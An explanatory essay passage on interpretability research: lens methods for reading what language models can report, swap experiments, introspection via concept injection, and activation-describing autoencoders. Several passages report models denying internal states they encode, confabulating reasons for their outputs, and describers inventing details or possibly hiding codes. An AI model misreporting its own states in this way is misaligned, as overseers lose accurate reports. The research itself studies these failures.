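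Even when training closes a gap, the model may have learned only a fixed response to one question. A model with the concept of an arrow's direction should also be able to describe the drawing with one arrow reversed, or work out which nodes are reachable from A, without separate training on each task.

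## Which encoded distinctions a language model can report and reason with

A language model can break lines at the right width without using a number, and can also state the number of characters when asked. Its activations encode line length in both cases, so decoding the length with a probe would not explain the difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, presents a way to tell the two cases apart. The paper identifies the part of an activation that disposes a model to say particular words, and tests whether the model also reasons with that part.

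The Anthropic paper covered in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) is about information that a system can report, reason with and use to control what it does. Those abilities also matter for whether the system has a concept. Axios notes that the paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times, but the paper takes no position on whether models feel anything.

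### The Jacobian lens

W_U is the fixed table of weights that turns the final activation into scores for the next token. Applying W_U to an activation from the middle of the network is less reliable, because the later layers have not transformed it yet. The Jacobian lens estimates how those layers would transform it.

Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount, Δh. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later positions, t′. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size:

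Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) Δh_ℓ,t

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table that shows how each number in the earlier activation affects each number in the final one. Multiplying the result by W_U gives the effect on every word's score.

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with what this particular prompt does with it. To separate them, the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

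J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Suppose a small step in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in three prompts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 1.2 in the first prompt, which asks about legs, but not in the other two. The lens associates the direction with "spider" because the step raises that score by 0.8 on average and the score of "eight" by only 0.4, even though the first prompt alone would suggest that the direction stands for "eight".

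To read an activation, the lens replaces all the later layers with the average table:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank every token in the vocabulary, and researchers look at the top few. Anthropic describes the aim as finding what the model "could talk about, if asked", which may differ from what it is about to output.

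Each token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction called the token's lens vector. Scoring an activation against a lens vector is much like applying a linear probe, except that the weights come from the network's later steps. Researchers supply no labels, so the lens can't learn a distinction from them as a probe can, but it finds only what tends to affect the words the network produces.

The results depend on how activations are decoded, as two older methods show. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to a middle activation. It finds much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers, but its output is mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens trains a matrix to predict the model's final output, and it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. On a prompt that the model solves by first working out "Mars" and then "red", the tuned lens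 shows "red" at almost every layer, whereas the Jacobian lens shows "Mars" first.

### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. The J-space is therefore defined as the set of all combinations of up to k lens vectors, with no negative weights. The limit k is usually 25 or less, because about 25 lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position.

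Suppose each activation has two numbers, k is 1, and three words have lens vectors pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. The activation (2, 0.5) lies on none of them. Its J-space part is the nearest point on any ray, (2, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0.5).

In this example the J-space part is most of the activation, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the experiments, it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Its content is meaningful only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the lens shows noise, and in later layers it shows mostly the next word.

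Sparse autoencoders give some idea of what lies outside the J-space. One dictionary entry that aligns well with the J-space is for numerical limits. It is active on phrases such as "restricted by a half-plane", even when the model is not about to say "limit". Entries that align poorly are mostly for bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. After the researchers excluded entries that simply produce the next word, at most about 15% of the rest aligned well. On the permissive view, all of these directions would be concepts.

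To test whether a model uses a word's lens vector, the researchers swap it with another word's. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and changes nothing else.

### Counting characters with and without number words

In the line-length experiment, the model continued a passage, stated its character count, or gave the first letter of that count. It was right on nearly every trial across eleven passages, but the lens output for the same text depended on the task. In one passage, no number appeared among the lens's top three words at any position when the model was continuing the text. Numbers appeared at twenty positions when it was asked for the count, and at even more when it was asked for the first letter, although that answer contained no number.

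The researchers swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. This changed the stated count from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but it did not change the line breaks.

The swap does almost nothing when no number word is active, because the amounts to be exchanged are all close to zero. The unchanged line breaks are therefore less informative than they seem. The empty readout is better evidence, because it shows that the model can keep track of line length without activating number words.

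The results are also coarse. An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, not 65. The first-letter test would give the same result if the model represented only "sixty-something", since all those numbers start with S. In another test, the researchers told models to silently count the characters in each line as they read. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". When the top word for Claude Opus 4.5 was a number, that number matched the true width between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the instruction's wording. That looks more like Gray's "40ish" than a concept of exactly 40, and none of the swaps tested a difference of one character.

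The stated count may not come from the encoding that controls the line breaks. The model could work it out separately when asked, for instance by adding up word lengths.

### Using Spanish without naming it

A second experiment avoids the problem of swapping words that aren't active. The researchers used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question:

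- Asked to name the language, the model changed its answer from "Spanish" to "French".
- Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The word for "hello" changed from "hola" to "bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc.
- Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage switched languages, it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

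Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap on nearly every trial, while its continuation of the text and detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only the one for report and flexible reasoning. The tasks that used the other route may have been easier, since the passage was still in Spanish and the model could continue it from the words alone. The experiment therefore shows that the model can continue the text without "Spanish" in the J-space, but the model may still sometimes use it for that.

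Models can also use grammatical properties even when their names don't appear in the lens. The model supplied "unacceptable" where a passage needed an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. Similarly, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not a question about dialect had made the dialect's name appear in the lens.

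The name can also be present without the property. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved, though real Python code moved it a great deal. Conversely, a past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. This resembles the difference between seeing a red tile and thinking about red with no tile in view. But a person who sees the tile can usually also think that it is red, and the model may likewise bring in the name when a question requires it.

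### Reasoning with a word that is never said

The lens selects directions for their effect on a model's output, so we would expect changing them to change the model's reports. It is less obvious that they should also affect its reasoning about something that never appears in the output.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in the lens in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the unstated step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

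The lens vector for "spider" might contain some of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, without any reasoning about spiders. Swapping the answers themselves provides a comparison. Swapping the intermediate word worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number.

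An attempt to repeat this in another model was less successful. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in the models persuasive, and repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the lens recovered intermediate words in tasks involving translation and misspellings. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model.

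When Qwen answered two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suggests this could happen without a chain of reasoning. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer may have been too easy to need two steps. The timing of the swaps is evidence against Nanda's explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but so far the best evidence for reasoning through unspoken words comes from Anthropic's models.

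Removing the J-space also affects some tasks more than others. The researchers deleted the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify a text's sentiment or find an answer in a passage. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

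### The small part that matters most

These experiments leave open whether the J-space has a special role. The model might encode "spider" in many ways, any of which would change the answer if altered. To test this, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder.

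The J-space part held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which here means its squared length. If a concept vector has length 10, its squared length is 100. The J-space part accounts for about 6.5 of that, so its length is about 2.5, and the remainder's length is about 9.7.

The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another, using either the J-space parts of the two concept vectors or the rest of those vectors. They ran a similar test with two-step questions, where the J-space part held 10–15% of the variance. The table shows how often each swap succeeded.

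| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question came top |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because the remainder could have worked indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder lost nearly all of its effect.

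The gap between 59% and 5% shows that a change of a given size affects reports far more if it lies in the J-space. The twelvefold ratio does not carry over to normal use, because the researchers rescaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same length in the naming experiment. This made the J-space part nearly four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is.

Some of this follows from how the researchers defined the J-space. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the writer Erik Hoel calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" because it rests on what a model can verbalise. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also argues that the researchers dropped most requirements for a global workspace, keeping mainly those that naturally accompany the ability to report something.

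Hoel's objection is about consciousness, but a similar one applies to concepts. If the lens is designed to find directions that affect reports, then finding that they affect reports is weak evidence of anything further. The results on reasoning are harder to dismiss in this way, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the model will use the direction that disposes it to say "spider" when working out how many legs the animal has, or that it will continue a Spanish passage without relying on the word "Spanish".

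### One swap for many questions

The generality constraint requires that a concept be available for more than one line of reasoning. To test this, the researchers used the same word in several questions, such as what the capital of France is, what most people there speak and which continent it is on. They then made the same swap in each question, for example from "France" to "China". If the same representation serves all the questions, the model should give China's capital, language and continent, and in this case it did.

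The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question, making 192 trials. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

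Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly active in the J-space. The model then usually kept giving the correct answer for the original word, so the swap had probably missed whatever the model was using. For number words, the researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representations of numbers may not align with the lens vectors for number tokens.

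Either way, the result makes it harder to use the line-length experiment to show that a model has flexible concepts of particular lengths. The strongest evidence of reuse is for countries, which are few, distinct and well known, whereas the evidence for numbers depends on the task. Sonnet 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 using the intermediate values 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition probably happens outside the J-space.

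The encoding of a word can also serve different functions at different depths in the model. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it. For example, after a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, they asked it to name either the country or a different one. Deleting "France" from the early part of the J-space left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. A model can therefore need an encoding to follow one instruction about something, even if it can name that thing without it.

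In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long ask how much the reusable representations have in common. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, in which they share mechanisms and influence one another. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace of the kind neuroscientists describe, which connects specialised modules. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong, but want more evidence before accepting the second.

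In one illustration, some representations might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, and the two groups might rarely interact. A model like that could report "41" and "line" but have trouble combining them in a new thought, which matters for whether they count as concepts. Swapping one country for another does not test whether a model can make such combinations, because the researchers supplied the rest of the thought in the question.

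### Distinctions that have no word

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can identify only what a single token names. If "photosynthesis" is an unspoken step in the model's reasoning, the lens can show at best the fragment "phot". Many models also split numbers into digits, and Nanda expects such models to have a direction for twenty-two even though they have no token for it.

A second method, the template lens, partly overcame this limit. The researchers chose about 12,700 common words, had Claude write short passages leading up to each one, and derived a vector for the word from the model's activations at the end of those passages. This lens showed "photosynthesis" as a whole word. Using it to swap "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" also changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens could not do. The model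 was already using these concepts, so a word's absence from the ordinary lens does not show that the model lacks the concept.

The language of the vocabulary also affects what a lens can reveal. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express more than most English ones. Nanda describes preliminary work in which tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or verse. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, but the lens can't show it because their vocabularies have no single token for it.

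Butlin and colleagues therefore separate the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", which would contain whatever the model can actually report and reason with. The W-space might have one representation for sheepdogs, and separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The two spaces probably overlap without matching. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, gives another reason for caution in a forum comment, which reports that adding only the part of concept vectors outside the J-space affected Llama-70B's processing even though the model denied that anything was there.

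A better vocabulary will not help with a shade that has no name. In the example of the two reds, any lens that lists words would show "red" for both. But an activation's J-space part also includes how strongly each word is active. One shade might be 1.0 "red" and 0.2 "orange", and the other 1.0 "red" and 0.3 "orange". The J-space would then contain the difference even though the words rank the same. This would fit Mandik's suggestion that people see an unnamed shade as more red than orange. The swaps replace one word with another, so they don't show whether later steps respond to such small differences in strength.

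A distinction might also stay out of the J-space because only one process uses it. Nanda argues that a shared direction is useful when many parts of the network write and read the same information, much as programmers agree on a standard format. If one circuit produces something that only one other circuit uses, the two can encode it in any way that works. The encoding that controls line breaks may be an example. Its absence from the J-space would then reflect how narrowly the model uses it, as well as a gap in the vocabulary.

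### Whether fine differences survive

Even a distinction that words can express may lose detail before it reaches the J-space. The researchers tested this by blending the input vectors for two countries, in proportions ranging from entirely one to entirely the other, and putting the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

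In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to have meaningful content, the activation stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. Two blends on the same side of the threshold would therefore be easy to tell apart in the early layers but much harder to tell apart later, at least along the line between the two countries. The jump was somewhat sharper inside the J-space than outside it.

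This looks like the step from analog to digital that Dretske's followers associate with forming a belief, and here the network performs it without a probe. It also suggests that a distinction could be decodable but impossible to report because the verbal part of the network keeps the category and discards the degree. But the result may not extend to shades or line lengths. Every sentence in the experiment called for one country or the other, and no real country is a blend of the two. There are real colours between red and orange, so training may have taught a model to preserve them.

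The remaining commentary is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that a mental content becomes conscious when a workspace broadcasts it throughout the brain. They say that entry into this workspace is all or nothing in people. They noted in an early draft that the paper did not establish this for the J-space, and the experiment with blended countries partly addresses this objection. They also point out that activity in the J-space is "spiky", with a few words standing out strongly, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates separate symbols. They suggest testing this more directly by showing a model an image at many levels of contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. The same test with a series of shades instead of contrasts would show whether colour reaches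 the J-space gradually or in a few steps.

Dehaene and Naccache treat the character count as a neat example of information moving from automatic to accessible processing when a task requires it. They also raise a doubt about capacity, because people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, far fewer than the 25 words active in the J-space. But many of those words overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

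### Whether a word in the lens is a concept in use

A word can appear in the lens without being part of the model's reasoning. After the model read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With longer lists of animals, nearly every animal on the list appeared in the lens, including those the model had not reached yet. The researchers interpret this as the model representing the category through a cluster of words, not as dozens of separate thoughts. Merely mentioning a topic in the prompt put it in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

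The lens also does not show how words fit together. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whether the model represented that spiders have eight legs or that eight spiders have legs. The researchers acknowledge that models may combine the words in ways the lens misses. If concepts are components of thoughts, a list of words identifies candidates for the components but does not show which thought they form.

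The swaps give better evidence than the list because they show which words the model depends on. By that standard, "spider" in the question about legs is a good candidate for a concept in use. "Spanish" is also a good candidate when the model names an author, but not when it continues the passage, even though the lens shows the word in both cases.

The line-length case is closer to what nonconceptualists describe. While the model continues the text, it keeps track of about 46 characters with no number word active. By the definition in *Yes, We Can*, this state would be nonconceptual if exercising the concept of 46 required an active word for it in the J-space. The failed swaps of number words make that doubtful, since the model answered those questions about numbers correctly using something the lens did not capture.

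## Whether a network can recognise its own earlier state

A model that tracks a line's length without any number word might still recognise the same length when it came up again. Under Kelly's re-identification condition, it would have to do so to have the concept "that length". A person can be tested by showing them a paint chip, putting it away, and asking a moment later whether another chip is the same colour. It is harder to say what would count as putting the first sample away for a transformer, because the model may still have access to what it computed about that sample.

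### What a transformer keeps

Each attention layer turns the activation at every position into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. At a later token, the layer compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which positions matter, then adds in a mixture of their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache.

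Suppose a picture of a colour chip in shade B comes at position 100 and a picture of a second chip at position 5,000. Unless the software has dropped old entries to save space, the stored numbers for the first chip are unchanged 4,900 tokens later, whereas a person's memory of a colour gets worse within seconds. The model may fail to attend to the right position, but if it does attend, it can compare the two chips as if they were side by side.

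The keys and values in the cache are the same ones the model used when the first chip appeared. Kelly's condition requires an interval without the experience, and it is hard to say there has been one while the original state can still be read. Someone could object that the cache is the model's memory, since it contains numbers the model computed rather than the picture, and a person's memory of a shade is presumably also left behind by perception. But if the cache counted as memory, every transformer would retain every shade it encoded, and the test would only show whether it could compare them.

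A new conversation starts with an empty cache and the same weights as before the first conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook with a section headed "LLMs are Memory-less Functions", assigns state management to the code around the model. If that code saves the picture of the chip and inserts it into the next conversation, the sample is back in view. If it instead saves a note such as "a slightly brownish red", the model is like the person who remembers only that the rose was pale apricot.

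### A fair recognition test

A fair test has to prevent the model from attending directly to the first chip when it judges the second. Researchers could show the model a chip, then a page of unrelated text, then a second chip, and ask whether the two have the same shade. They would let the unrelated text attend to the first chip, but block attention to it from the second chip and the question. The model could then use only what it had carried forward into the activations for the unrelated text. Alternatively, they could start a new conversation and give the model a note it had written earlier.

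The scoring must also not reward a model for always answering "same", so psychologists count two things. In the task that *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images* (2026) describes, people watch a long series of pictures, some of which return after 41 to 59 others. Answering "seen" to a repeated picture is a hit, and answering "seen" to a new one is a false alarm. A standard measure of sensitivity, d′, combines the two rates:

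d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.645 for 95% and −1.645 for 5%. A model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29. A model that outputs "same" 90% of the time regardless of the input has a d′ of 0, because its hit and false alarm rates are equal.

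The following numbers are invented to illustrate what the test could show.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two close reds, side by side | 95% | 5% | 3.29 |
| Two close reds, after an interval, first chip still available to attention | 94% | 6% | 3.11 |
| Two close reds, after an interval, first chip blocked | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Red and blue, after an interval, first chip blocked | 97% | 3% | 3.76 |

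A model with these results could distinguish the reds but would not retain the difference. Without the test that blocks the route, the second row would look like good memory. The last row is a control showing that blocking attention did not stop the model from interpreting the question or remembering colours in general. With 100 trials of each kind, guessing could easily produce a d′ between about −0.35 and 0.35, so detecting a small d′ would need many more trials.

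Three further precautions would help:

- The second chip should appear in a different place and at a different size, so that the model can't succeed by matching two identical pictures.
- If the model writes a note, researchers should give the same note to a person or another model. If they can pick out the right chip from it, the words carried the shade, and the model's success doesn't show that it remembered how the shade looked.
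- A probe should test the activations for the unrelated text. If it can still tell the shades apart there while d′ is 0, the model carried the difference forward and didn't use it.

A brief literature search found no test of this kind on shades, line lengths or other fine-grained distinctions. The closest tests use larger differences. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), vision-language models receive a series of pictures and report whether the current one matches an earlier one in category, identity or position. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) has them report or compare an object's properties after irrelevant pictures. In both, the earlier pictures presumably stay in the model's input, as in the second row of the table.

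*Déjà View* (2026) comes closer to testing recognition after the sample is gone. Its model, built for memory tasks, sees a sample picture, then a delay with no picture, then a test picture. Two different chairs don't count as a match, so remembering "chair" is not enough. But chairs usually differ in many ways that have names, so the model could succeed by remembering those features. Success by a system with a purpose-built memory also would not show that an ordinary language model has the same ability.

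### Recalling an inserted concept

Other experiments test whether models can report their own earlier states. This is more demanding than Kelly's requirement in one respect, because recognising a shade takes no knowledge of one's own activations. But it is also less demanding, since the states differ as much as "bread" and "justice" do.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection. Lindsey made a concept vector for each of 50 words, by the same kind of subtraction as in the J-space experiments, and added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say that it did, name the right concept, and report the detection before mentioning the word. The order mattered because a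 model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own output.

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. d′ is undefined when there are no false alarms, but a common correction, counting half a false alarm instead of zero, gives a d′ of about 1.7. The low success rate therefore partly reflects a strong tendency to answer "no". Some failures were odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

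Injecting a vector might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small open models, injection increased the tendency to say "yes" just as much on a factual question whose answer was no, which fully explained the apparent detections. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead asks models which of ten earlier positions received the injection, a question that a bias towards "yes" would not help them answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

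Two of Lindsey's other experiments are more relevant to recognition. In the first, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. A second model judged which of ten words the named word was closest to, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the Claude models did well above chance at both naming the concept and copying the sentence exactly, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar result with pictures. Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept as a thought, without reporting it as visible, in 34.7% of trials. It had false alarms in 0.3% of trials without an injection.

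In the second experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations for the preceding sentence, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and sometimes gave a made-up reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the word had appeared, did not have the same effect.

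Of these experiments, this one is closest to re-identification, because the answer depends on whether a present word fits an earlier state. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model can't have worked out the answer from the text alone. But the earlier state was still in the cache, and no one tested whether the model could tell bread from toast. A version for fine distinctions could inject the difference between shades A and B, then show a chip and ask whether it matches.

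### What the cache carries and what the model reports

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model about it. They had also fixed the wording of the first exchange in advance, so the only trace of the concept was in the cached keys and values.

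When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model a plain question, its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, these rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Treating each pair as false-alarm and hit rates gives a d′ of about 0.13 for the plain question and 2.15 with the added text. The weights and injection method were the same, so a recognition test with only the plain question would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

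The signal was present even when the model answered "no". Using the logit lens to read the intermediate layers, the researchers found that after an injection the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having such states, but they did not test this.

The model could also partly identify the injected concept. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, in shuffled order, and read the probabilities of the digits near the end of the network. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. With the best of 24 prompts, the answers gave 1.66 bits about which concept had been injected, slightly more than it takes to narrow nine options down to three. Results varied widely between concepts. The model picked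 "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was injected, but never picked "cats" or "bread".

There are reasons to be cautious about the 39.9%. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted towards "yes" after an injection, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their method may show only that the injected concept persists, not that the model recognises it as something that happened earlier.

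### Noticing a change and knowing what it was

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that detecting an injected concept and naming it are largely separate in Gemma3-27B. In detection, certain features in the later layers push the model towards answering "no" by default, and an injection activates many earlier features that suppress those later features. Naming relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

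The ability to detect injections came from training after the model had learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so it could hardly tell the two apart (d′ was roughly zero). In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has published versions from each stage, the ability appeared at the stage that trains the model on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers.

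The trained models can also detect more than their usual detection rates suggest. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms, on concepts that were not used to train the vector.

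Detection alone would not satisfy Kelly. A model that notices something unusual at an earlier position has not yet distinguished shade A from shade B, since both might have seemed equally unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even accurate detection is knowledge of the model's own state, since it might be a general sensitivity to anything irregular. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, that study found that models able to detect injections could not reliably tell them from comparable changes to the text. This objection is weaker against results on naming, because a general sensitivity would not let a model identify which of nine concepts had been injected.

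All these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date.

### Descriptions from a second model

If a model can't report a distinction itself, another model may be able to describe the activation that contains it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to do this for several Claude models. Both models in a pair start as copies of the Claude model whose activations are being explained. One, the describer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

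Training begins with summaries of texts that another Claude model has written, so that the describer learns to produce readable prose. After that, the describer earns a reward according to how close the reconstruction comes. The researchers measure this with

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

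The descriptions capture some things that affect behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, though only about half the time.

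The method is weakest on fine distinctions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the describer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that such invented details increase with training in open models, and propose a different training signal that limits the increase.

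The score also does little to reward the describer for mentioning small differences. A fine difference can account for almost none of the variation in the activations, as with the two reds in the colour network, so a description that left it out would score almost as well.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the description was true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it would show only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. If the describer always wrote "Monday" for shade A and "Tuesday" for shade B, the reconstructor could learn to recover both activations exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely.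 But the test doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because false statements can also survive translation.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A describer is a language model with its own knowledge, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* how easily this can be mistaken for the target's knowledge. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a describer based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when given the target's activations. The same model without the describer training also averaged 64% when given only the original text.

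They then trained target models on facts about invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries that were absent from the describers' training data. Two existing methods of description got none of these facts right. Both still got none right in a follow-up that had fewer possible answers, even though one describer had been trained on other people from the same invented world. A linear probe averaged 25% in the follow-up, against 10% for guessing, so the activations contained at least some of the information. When real attributes had been shuffled among the people, the describers' answers matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

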